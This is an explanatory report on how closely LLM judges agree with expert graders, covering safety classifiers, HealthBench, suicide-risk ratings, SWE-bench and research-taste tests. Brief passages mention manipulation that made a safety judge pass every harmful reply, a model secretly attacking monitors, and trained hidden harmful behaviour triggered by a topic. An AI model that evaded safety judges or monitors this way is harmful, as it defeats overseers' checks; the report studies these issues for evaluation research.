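A judge can also fail because the world has changed since its training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 judges 194 prompts that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. Explanations did not consistently help on a second set of prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because the judges could already interpret most of the terms.

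The judges adapted less well to a changed definition of safety. The researchers altered their policy in two ways, one of which made every mention of a risky subject unsafe. In the multilingual set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed the altered definitions more than twice as well, so they had probably been able to follow the instructions but had relied on what they learned about safety in training.

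Most of these tests asked judges about users' prompts, although the researchers report a similar pattern for replies. A judge that agrees well with experts who follow common criteria may keep applying those criteria even when a team gives it unusual ones from its own experts. Psychiatrist C, for example, wanted every reply to remind the user that it came from an AI.

### Are newer judges less affected?

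Many of the judges in these studies are old. *Safer or Luckier?* tested models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may rely less on style. The best evidence from a large group of recent judges is about the general quality of answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011.

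Norman and colleagues' judges matched most of the human votes in MT-Bench, but surface features such as length can predict about two thirds of those votes. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on deliberately lengthened answers and found that some, including a Llama model, clearly favoured the longer version, while Claude clearly favoured the shorter one. A team should therefore test the judge it plans to use.

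Recent judges still have other weaknesses. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, even though its verdicts were highly consistent from run to run. The judges' rankings also depended on the test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognise objectively correct answers.

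The strongest evidence that safety judges can resist changes in style comes from *Style Over Substance* by Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026). They added fixed pieces of text to 600 replies, leaving the replies themselves unchanged, and tested eight judges, one of them a keyword rule. Text that changed only the tone reversed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for each of the other language-model judges. With every addition, OpenAI's safety model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b changed no more verdicts than when it judged the same reply again.

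Adding a sentence is a milder change than rewriting the whole reply, so these results don't show that the same judges would correctly judge the stories in *Know Thy Judge*. The replies also came from older models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. And people can search for a judge's weak points. In a separate test by Eiras and colleagues, deliberate manipulation led WildGuard to pass every harmful reply.

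The instructions mattered as well as the model. GPT-4o-mini reversed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts after one addition, which made a new claim as well as changing the tone. With different instructions, it reversed only 1.7%. Both sets of instructions told it to score the content and ignore the tone, but the more effective set was shorter and asked only about usable harmful content. A team can't tell whether a judge will follow its instructions just by reading them, so the team should repeat the style test whenever it changes the instructions or the model.

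## What do direct comparisons with expert graders show?

LLM judges that follow written criteria can agree with qualified people on health advice about as often as those people agree with each other. This is little evidence that the judges notice faults the criteria don't mention, and agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee an accurate overall score.

### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models handle conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A judge decides whether a reply meets each criterion.

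Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for explaining how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 points available, so a reply that did all four useful things but also invented clinical information would get (22 − 8)/22, or about 0.64.

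To check LLM judges, OpenAI collected physicians' verdicts on 34 general criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed these data in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. The data contain 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing a reply with a criterion. Most cases had verdicts from two physicians. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and 77% of all verdicts were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would therefore match a physician about as often as another physician would.

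HealthBench avoids this problem by using macro F1, which calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two. The judge that always answers "met" would score about 0.44. GPT-4.1, the original judge, scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

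This check doesn't cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for single conversations. Gemma graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on those criteria and more strictly on the general ones, so a judge's results on general criteria may not hold for the conversation-specific ones.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, tested judges on conversation-specific criteria. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan's health system. Pairs of physicians independently decided whether a reply met each criterion, and a review group then settled their disagreements, producing 997 final labels. The best judge, Qwen3.8-27B, got an F1 score of 0.851 against these labels, higher than the 0.756 the physicians got against each other.

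The judge looks better than the physicians here partly because the final labels contain less error than one physician's verdicts. Comparing the physicians with the final labels has the opposite problem, because their own verdicts helped to set them. If each final label sides with one of the two physicians, both match it when they agree and one matches it when they don't. They agreed on 75.6% of the items they both labelled, so their average match with the final labels must be:

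75.6% + 24.4%/2 = 87.8%

That would probably put them slightly ahead of the judge, but even two people tossing coins would average 75% against labels set this way. A fairer test would compare the judge with a physician who did not help set the labels.

### Clinicians and a test of suicide risk

VERA-MH, in which simulated users at different levels of suicide risk talk to chatbots, allows a more direct comparison. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six licensed clinicians rated 90 conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation without knowing which chatbot it involved. They rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, including whether it asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The main ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and "high potential for harm".

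Three clinicians and GPT-4o, acting as the judge, assessed 90 conversations on five aspects. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-4o reached 0.81 against their majority verdict, but this comparison favors the judge because a majority is less noisy than one clinician. It is fairer to count disagreements with individual clinicians. The clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairwise comparisons, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350, about 17% in both cases.

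The four LLM judges still didn't always recognise the most harmful behaviour. When the clinicians' majority rating was "high potential for harm", the judges gave the same rating 77% to 85% of the time. With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the majority ranged from 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o itself to 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. The judge may not be the only reason for this gap, since each chatbot had only 30 conversations and the clinicians also agreed with each other most about GPT-4o.

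All the clinicians and authors worked for Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. They may share views about good care that clinicians elsewhere would question, so an outside panel would be a useful further check.

AICompanionBench has many more labelled conversations but no expert labels. Ren and colleagues report that its 20 judges each agreed with one trained annotator on between 26% and 86% of 2,123 conversations. The annotator's first labels matched the judges' most common answers at a kappa of 0.59, and the annotator then revised the labels in light of those answers. The biology test in the RAND report had expert labels, but for only 48 questions.

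### Why specific criteria help

Two clinicians who score the radiator reply from 1 to 5 for safety might agree completely about what it contains but disagree about how much each part matters. One might give it a 1 because it endorses the delusion, while the other gives it a 3 because it also includes a crisis line. If they are instead asked "Does it treat the messages as real?" and "Does it give a crisis number?", they will probably both answer yes to each question. The points assigned to each question then set how much each part matters, so the judge doesn't have to infer the clinicians' priorities.

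After VERA-MH's developers made its questions more specific, its judge gave the best and worst ratings about as often as clinicians did. In the early trial described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, the judge rated the chatbot's behaviour "best practice" 88% of the time, compared with 46% for clinicians. Clinicians gave the worst rating 7% of the time, and the judge never gave it. In the later study, the judge gave the top rating 28% of the time and clinicians 31%, while the worst rating was given 22% of the time by the judge and 24% by clinicians. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the improvement to narrower questions and a fixed order for working through them. These probably contributed, along with the other changes between the two rounds.

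The HealthBench physicians sometimes disagreed even when they were given specific criteria. Unlike the psychiatrists who disagreed about chatbot replies, they differed little in strictness, which accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something they needed to know. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases in which the medical question had no settled answer, about the same as when nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing details to a conversation may therefore reduce disagreement more than rewriting the criterion would, although most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

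A criterion can also look specific while combining several requirements. OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. According to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, at least three physicians wrote and reviewed the criteria for each conversation. Dixit (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had a language model look for flaws in these criteria, and it flagged 29.6% as bundles of several requirements. (The rate varied severalfold between five models, so the exact figure means little.)

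Suppose a criterion gives 6 points for naming all three warning signs of a stroke, and a reply names two. The reply gets no points, but it would get 4 if each sign had its own 2-point criterion. If the criterion instead asks for at least one sign, the same reply gets all 6. Dixit split criteria like these into equal parts and had the same replies rescored, which changed scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations.

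### What the criteria leave out

Suppose the criteria for the radiator reply ask only for a warm tone, advice about sleep and a crisis number. A clinician and a judge could then agree on every criterion even though the reply helps the man prepare a confrontation. The clinician would notice this, but the form has no place to record it.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested written criteria by inserting known errors into medical replies and leaving the rest unchanged. The criteria could miss clinically important errors, especially ones their writers had not anticipated. New criteria aimed at these errors caught some of them but also flagged the original replies, so it was hard to tell how much the additions had helped. The inserted errors may also differ from the errors that models make on their own.

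Criteria can also reward the wrong thing. In one Japanese test conversation about acute chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The reply scored 0.51 under a direct translation of the original criteria, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the criteria that Hisada and colleagues had adapted to Japan. The judge followed its instructions under both sets of criteria, but none of the 54 replies from 18 models met the translated criterion about calling for help, while 48 met the adapted one.

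The problem was much less visible in the overall results, where the two sets of criteria put about 91% of pairs of models in the same order. But when the researchers scored the same replies under both sets, the verdicts differed on 17.7% of the criteria whose wording had changed, compared with 7.3% when they scored replies twice on unchanged criteria. A ranking can therefore be stable even when many verdicts about individual replies are wrong.

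Experts can disagree when they write criteria as well as when they apply them. Hisada and colleagues found original HealthBench criteria that gave 7 points for advising a patient to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice. Other criteria penalised desirable first-aid advice. A judge that applied these criteria perfectly could still give a score that no physician would defend.

Experts can reveal missing criteria by giving an overall verdict on some outputs before they see the list of criteria. If a clinician calls a reply dangerous but it scores well on every criterion, the list probably needs another criterion.

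### Code that passes its tests

Software researchers have directly compared fixed checks with experts' overall verdicts. Their results concern software quality rather than safety, but automatic tests of code have the same weakness as written criteria, because they can detect only the problems someone wrote a test for.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. A model changes the code to fix a problem, and automatic tests check the result. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes by five models and some human changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each change.

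The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their verdicts were either noisy or stricter than the original ones. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower on the maintainers' verdicts than on the tests.

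Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't fix the problem. The comparison probably favoured the models slightly, because the maintainers knew that the changes had passed tests, and METR told them not to mind if a change didn't include new tests. But the models had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

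The tests were much more reliable when they rejected a change. Maintainers also reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one problem. A team could therefore use tests like these to discard bad changes, but would still need a maintainer to approve the rest.

In a smaller comparison that METR ran earlier, in 2025, its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and knew that an AI had written it. The changes in those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

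### Checking the final label

Safety tests often combine several verdicts into one label or score, and how they do so determines what happens to the judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly says "yes" to 10% of the items that deserve a "no". If a test calls a chatbot unsafe whenever at least one of five replies gets a "yes", a chatbot with five safe replies will fail with probability:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

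If its errors are independent, a judge with 90% specificity on single replies would have only 59% specificity on the final label.

VERA-MH has a similar rule, under which the most severe problem a rater finds in one aspect of a conversation decides the rating for that aspect. This probably helps explain why, in 63 of the 229 disagreements between clinicians, one chose the best rating and the other the worst, since a difference over one item on the form can be enough to separate them that far. The VERA-MH study compared these combined ratings, so its agreement figures already include the effect of the rule.

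When a test adds up points, errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but errors in the same direction accumulate. Hisada and colleagues measured both the judges' agreement on single criteria and the average error in a reply's total score, which runs from 0 to 1:

| Compared with the final labels | F1 on single criteria | Average error in total score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.851 | 0.144 |
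| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.847 | 0.197 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |

The first three judges are almost equal on single criteria, so a team that looked only at those would have little reason to prefer one. But Gemini's average error in the total score is more than a third larger than Qwen's.

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) checked final labels for this reason. Their method gets a model to describe hidden behaviour it learned in training, such as giving harmful advice only when a conversation involves the sea. One judge decided whether each description matched the real behaviour, and another step sorted those that didn't into categories, such as "made up" or too general to be useful. By these labels, an older method produced made-up behaviour in 59% of its answers and the new one in 29%.

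Six raters (the first author, three volunteers and two AI models) then labelled samples of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which method had produced each answer, so this was not a test against specialists. The judge's agreement with the raters' majority (kappa) was 0.53 on whether a description matched the behaviour, 0.38 on whether it was made up, and only 0.15 on whether a correct description was broad or narrow.

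The researchers used the raters' labels to correct the judge's totals. The method works even when a sample contains more of the rare categories than the full data do:

corrected share = sum over categories of (share of answers the judge put there × share of those that raters call made up)

Suppose the judge labels 40% of answers as made up, and raters agree on 80% of those but also label 20% of the remaining answers as made up. The corrected share of made-up answers is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 44%. In the actual study, the correction reduced the new method's advantage from a factor of 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.7, depending on which raters' labels the researchers used.

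The correction was larger for broad descriptions. For a model trained to give false answers, the judge counted 420 of 500 descriptions as broad and correct. Based on the raters' labels, the researchers estimate that only 110 to 150 were broad.

Even in this check, the researchers corrected only the rates for single answers, not the study's main measure, which counts a question as a success if any of five answers describes the hidden behaviour. The judge accepted about 25% more answers than the human majority did, so the reported success rates are probably too high.

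## Would citations do for judging AI safety research?

There is no good evidence that citations would do. A research proposal has no citations yet, and nobody seems to have measured how closely citations match experts' opinions of finished AI safety papers. Researchers have checked LLM judges against experts on safety proposals and against citations on a different kind of AI paper. That makes AI research the nearest parallel to the medical case, but in medicine Thelwall and colleagues could make both checks on the same articles.

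### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The check against experts comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project of the AI company Anthropic and its fellowship programme. *TASTE* tested whether a model, given two proposals for safety research, can tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. A model that could do this might take over some of the work of choosing projects.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. One prompt came from the worry that a model secretly working against its operators might attack a monitoring system at weak points nobody had thought to test. One proposal was to compare attacks by a model that has only read a description of the system with attacks by a model that has also seen records of its own work inside it.

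Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language-model idea) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them read each proposal:

1. Each researcher scored a prompt's three proposals alone and reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
2. The four researchers split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
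3. Each researcher revised their own scores and confidence.

REF experts also scored alone and then conferred, but they had to settle on one score. Here the two pairs never spoke to each other, so agreement between them can't come from one researcher persuading another. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal:

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
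|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance (50%). Discussion didn't improve agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards, and that 68% comes from just 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 12 points either way.

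Averaging the two partners' first scores gave 57%, so the discussions may have done more than cancel out random errors. A language model sorted the 129 disagreements in the transcripts by their main cause. In 32% of them, someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or one researcher didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix problems like these. In another 44%, the researchers disagreed about what would work, or about how much weight to give importance, novelty and feasibility, which is a difference in standards like the one among the psychiatrists.

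### The final 92 pairs

For the test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the label. Nearly three quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so gaps this large were uncommon. The filter left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. That left 92 pairs, 74 of which combine proposals written for different prompts.

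Researchers from the other discussion pairs agreed with these labels 77% of the time. This is an estimate, because often no single researcher outside the original pair had scored both proposals. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another researcher's score for the second. For the 50 pairs of proposals where one outside researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

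If all the researchers make independent errors equally often, the ceiling formula implies that with 77% agreement, a perfect judge would match about 87% of the labels. That assumption is probably wrong. The labels come from researchers who were very sure of their scores, while the scores they were compared with came from researchers with any level of confidence. The ceiling is above 87% if the labels are therefore more accurate than the other scores, but it could be lower if some pairs are much harder than others.

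The labels also depend heavily on two of the ten researchers, who supplied 65 of the 92, while four supplied none. The two researchers' preferences can't be entirely personal, since other researchers mostly shared them. But when Baig and colleagues removed every pair containing one of the four most frequent proposals, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs was only about 70%.

### Nineteen models near chance

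The models predicted which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher, using the same guidance the researchers had received. Each model judged every pair in both orders, with and without the original prompts, and its average answer was scored. Claude Fable 5 matched the most labels, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59%. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the fewest, at 41%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

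These results look very much like guessing. If 19 people tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs, the best would score about 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The 19 models' scores are also about as spread out as the coin-tossers' would be.

The evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is somewhat better. Its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. When it scored proposals one at a time, its score also rose, from 46% to 58%. No other model improved in both formats. But both tests used the same 92 pairs, so a lucky set of pairs could have raised its score in each.

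The newer models did not clearly do better than the older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest, matched 56% of the labels. Claude Opus 5, the most recent, matched 51%, and OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models matched 48% each.

Noisy labels explain only part of the poor results. On the 63 pairs where researchers from the other discussion pair mostly agreed with the label, Fable 5 still matched only 64%. If the ceiling is 87%, its overall score of 60% means that it picked the better proposal with probability *q*, where:

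0.87*q* + 0.13(1 − *q*) = 0.60

This gives *q* = 0.64. By the same formula, a single researcher would be right 87% of the time.

The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less certain than these figures suggest. The 17-point gap on the full set is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, and with so few pairs, a gap that small could easily be luck.

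### What misled the judges

Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, but changed Fable 5's by only four. Models that reacted more to the order tended to have lower scores (*r* = −0.46), even though each score averaged the two orders. With 19 models, this correlation is barely significant at the usual threshold.

The original prompts seem to have caused more trouble. The models, like the researchers, were told that every proposal answered its prompt well enough and that only the quality of the research mattered. Yet when both proposals in a pair answered the same prompt, 42% of the explanations from five leading models relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the proposals came from different prompts.

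When Fable 5 could see the prompts, it matched the labels for 69% of the 74 pairs from different prompts, but only 31% of the 18 pairs from the same prompt. With the prompts hidden, it matched 61% and 47%. Across the five models, hiding the prompts improved accuracy on same-prompt pairs by 17 points on average, which is only about three more correct answers per model.

Baig and colleagues also asked the same five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was more feasible and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated with their own importance ratings at 0.56 to 0.83, but those ratings correlated with the researchers' labels at only 0.07 to 0.23.

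The novelty ratings, by contrast, correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51 but had almost no relationship with the models' own preferences. The models could apparently detect something that the researchers valued, but it had little effect on their choices. A judge asked about novelty might therefore do better than one asked for an overall verdict, much as specific criteria helped in health. This would need testing on new pairs, because a pattern found by searching through 92 pairs may not hold for others.

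### A fair test of taste?

The researchers and the models may both be capable of better judgement than they showed, because neither had much time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A committee deciding how to spend four months of someone's work would probably take longer and look up earlier work. The models mostly used a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) or fewer to reach each answer.

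The researchers could also talk to each other, while each model worked alone. This matters because the researchers' scores were unreliable before they talked. For proposals from different prompts with a two-point gap and strong confidence, their agreement was 59% before discussion and 79% afterwards. The two figures cover different sets of pairs, but the first is close to Fable 5's result. *TASTE* is therefore evidence that models do worse than researchers who have conferred, and weaker evidence that they do worse than a researcher working alone. Letting several models discuss each pair would make the comparison fairer.

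The filter also kept only pairs in which one researcher saw a clear winner, so a good score would not show that a model can choose between two strong proposals, which is often the harder decision in practice. Including contested pairs would not fix this, because when experts disagree there is no agreed answer to score the model against. The filter makes sense for a test, but a team that used the winning model to select projects would be relying on it in cases the test left out.

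The researchers' preferences are the target here, but nobody has carried out the 135 proposals they judged, so we also don't know which ones would have produced useful research.

### Predicting which papers attract citations

Citations would record how often later papers referred to the work, and collecting them takes no expert's time. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) used citations to test whether models could pick out promising research on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers.

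They started with 200 papers from early 2024 that each had at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new training methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning. Their measure was citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. They fitted a straight line to each paper's count over its first 15 months:

citations after *t* months = *a* + *bt*

The slope *b* is the citation velocity. If a paper has about 10 citations after one month, 18 after two and 26 after three, its velocity is 8 citations a month.

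A model first reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. A judge then compared the ideas two at a time, and the researchers used its choices to rank the ideas with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. They then correlated this ranking with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Asking which project would attract citations faster, rather than which was better, made no clear difference, so the models' poor results weren't just due to a different idea of quality. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, didn't help much. Gemini's score reached 0.525 only when it saw each paper's whole introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

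These models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better. The test has no human baseline, so we don't know whether experts could have predicted the citations. *TastyBench* calls citation velocity a flawed measure that may partly reflect famous authors or access to computing power. All 38 papers had been published and were fairly well cited, so the test can't show whether a judge would recognise an idea that will fail.

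Baig and colleagues list *AI can learn scientific taste* (Tong and colleagues, 2026) as another study that measures taste by citations. A team could also train a judge on citation counts. That judge would probably agree with citations quite well, but the agreement would no longer be independent evidence of good judgement.

### Matching ideas to later papers

Later research can also be used to judge ideas that nobody has carried out. Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) matches ideas from language models to later high-impact papers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for whole research communities. They gave six models a collection of papers published up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, none of them AI safety. They then compared the proposals with papers people published in 2026.

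The comparison covered both the papers each proposal cited and its ideas. The researchers used the similarity among papers from 2026 as the human level. The models reached about 26% of that level for citations and 18% for ideas. They often chose problems similar to those human researchers chose, but seldom arrived at similar methods.

A proposal that matches no later paper might be a bad idea, or a good one that everyone missed. To find out which was more likely, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to review proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. This agreement between experts and later publications gives some support to using the later literature as a proxy, though the experts may also have favoured ideas that resembled what their field was already doing.

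### What would citations miss in safety?

We can't use these results to estimate how well citations would work for judging safety research. The earlier calculations require the correlation between citations and expert scores, which we don't have for safety papers. That correlation varied widely between fields in the REF, so using the figure from medicine would be little more than a guess.

Citations may be a poor proxy for the value of AI safety research. Suppose a careful study finds that a popular method of monitoring AI agents misses most sabotage, and three companies stop relying on it. Like the knee trial, the study may prevent a lot of harm without attracting many citations. A method that makes models both safer and more capable might be cited far more, because researchers with no interest in safety would use it too.

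Citation databases may also miss some of the best work. The guidance for *TASTE* describes a top-scoring proposal as one that would make a good post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and databases often cover blogs poorly.

Citations are also slow. The proposals in *TASTE* were for four-month projects, and *TastyBench* counted citations for 15 months. Even if a team published its results on the day it finished, the count would not be complete until 19 months after the decision to fund the project. All 19 models in the *TASTE* results came out within about nine months, so a judge checked this way would probably be obsolete before the check was finished.

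### Scoring the results instead

A more direct check is to run the experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this for eight research tasks, such as training language models and making them resist hostile prompts. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every run, wrote the code. This separated the choice of experiments from programming skill. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to do the same job with the same coding model.

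A model's compute multiplier compared the computing time it needed to reach a given score with the time the best expert attempt needed. If the expert attempt took 40 hours on a chip and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average, it needed less than half as much computing time as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the average cost.

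*TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In *TasteVal*, the problem is already chosen, every attempt gets a numerical score, and a model that runs a bad experiment loses a few hours before it can try something else. In *TASTE*, the model has to decide, without any feedback, whether a problem is worth months of work. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested. Strong results on one test are therefore weak evidence about the other. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that they designed their tasks to be easy to verify.

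In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) let the models choose the questions. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small follow-up experiments. They usually proposed five at a time, ranked them, and predicted whether each would reach a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then tried to run every experiment, including those ranked last, and managed to run 412. This is a strength of the design, because we rarely learn how the projects a committee rejected would have turned out.

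Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. A model's first choice matched the experiment the auditors rated most valuable more often than a random pick would have. But there was no evidence that the models chose better than always taking the first experiment on the list as written. Because the auditors were language models, and two of them were also among the six being tested, the study measures agreement between models and does not show whether human experts would have valued the same experiments.

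Even a measured result can be a poor standard for judging research. For one paper, models wrote four proposals for testing whether a model's own errors do more damage than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold for success at a difference of five percentage points, and their experiments passed. The fourth set it at eight, and its experiment failed. The reviewers read all four results as support for the same idea. Counting passes would have marked the fourth experiment as a failure only because its threshold was stricter, so someone still had to interpret the evidence.

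### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared expert scores, citations and an LLM judge's scores for the same AI safety papers, a comparison Thelwall and colleagues made for medical papers. The studies' reviews of earlier work don't mention one for AI safety either, though it may exist elsewhere.

To test whether citations would do, a team could take 200 safety papers from the same year, including obscure ones and ones that report failures. Four researchers would score each paper without seeing its authors, where it appeared or how many citations it had. They would follow the steps used in *TASTE*, working in two pairs that confer separately. An LLM judge would score the same text using the same guidance, and the team would compare each paper's citations with the average for its topic. The team could then calculate the correlations between expert scores, judge scores and citations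 on the same papers, and check whether the judge and the citations made opposite mistakes, as they seemed to do for *The Lancet* and *NEJM*.

The main requirement is expert time. If each researcher spent an hour on each paper, the scoring alone would take 800 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work for one person.

A harder problem is that papers old enough to have many citations are probably in the judge's training data. The judge might then give a famous paper a high score for its reputation, which would inflate the judge's agreement with citations. Papers published after the judge's training would avoid this, but they have few citations. The team could record the experts' and the judge's scores for new papers now and add the citations in two years. The judge would be old by then, but the team would also learn how closely citations match experts' scores in safety research, which would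 remain useful for checking later judges.

This would still miss proposals that nobody carries out. To include them, a funder could choose some projects at random from a list that experts and a judge had scored, so that proposals with low scores also had a chance to succeed. Under the fellowship terms in *TASTE*, each project would need up to two people for four months and about $60,000 of computing. Twenty projects would cost about $1.2 million in computing alone. Experiments as small as Kanke's, which had to finish within 45 minutes on one chip, would be far cheaper, but they probably couldn't answer many important safety questions.

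## How many expert labels are needed, and what can cheap labels add?

A few hundred expert labels are often enough to estimate how many of a model's outputs are harmful. Showing that a judge rarely misses harm takes more expert labels, especially when harm is rare. Cheap labels, used alongside expert labels, can help with both.

### Correcting a judge with a small random sample

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies in a safety test, and the team can pay experts to label 300 of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines those labels with the judge's:

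1. The judge labels all 10,000 replies and flags 1,200, or 12%.
2. Experts label 300 replies chosen at random, without seeing the judge's labels.
3. The team compares the two sets of labels on those 300. Say the experts call 33 replies harmful and the judge flags 42, catching 26 of the 33 and wrongly flagging 16 others.
4. The mean gap between expert and judge is (33 − 42)/300, or −3 percentage points.
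5. Adding this gap to the judge's overall rate gives 12% − 3% = 9%.

The experts' labels alone would have given 33/300, or 11%. The judge helps because it flagged 14% of the sampled replies but only 12% of all replies, so the sample probably contained a slightly higher share of harmful replies than the full set.

The judge's mistakes don't bias this estimate, because the experts measure their average effect on a random sample of the same replies. A poor judge does make the estimate noisier, sometimes noisier than the expert labels alone. A tuned version of the method avoids this by giving the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

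estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 the estimate is the 9% above, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge and is 11%. In this example the best value of λ is about 0.59, which gives 9.8%. The 95% margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points for the experts alone, 3.1 with λ = 1, and 2.7 with the best λ.

### How many labels does a judge save?

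When there are many unlabelled outputs, the tuned estimate's variance is 1 − *r*² times that of the expert labels alone, where *r* is the correlation between judge and experts. The number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls by the same factor:

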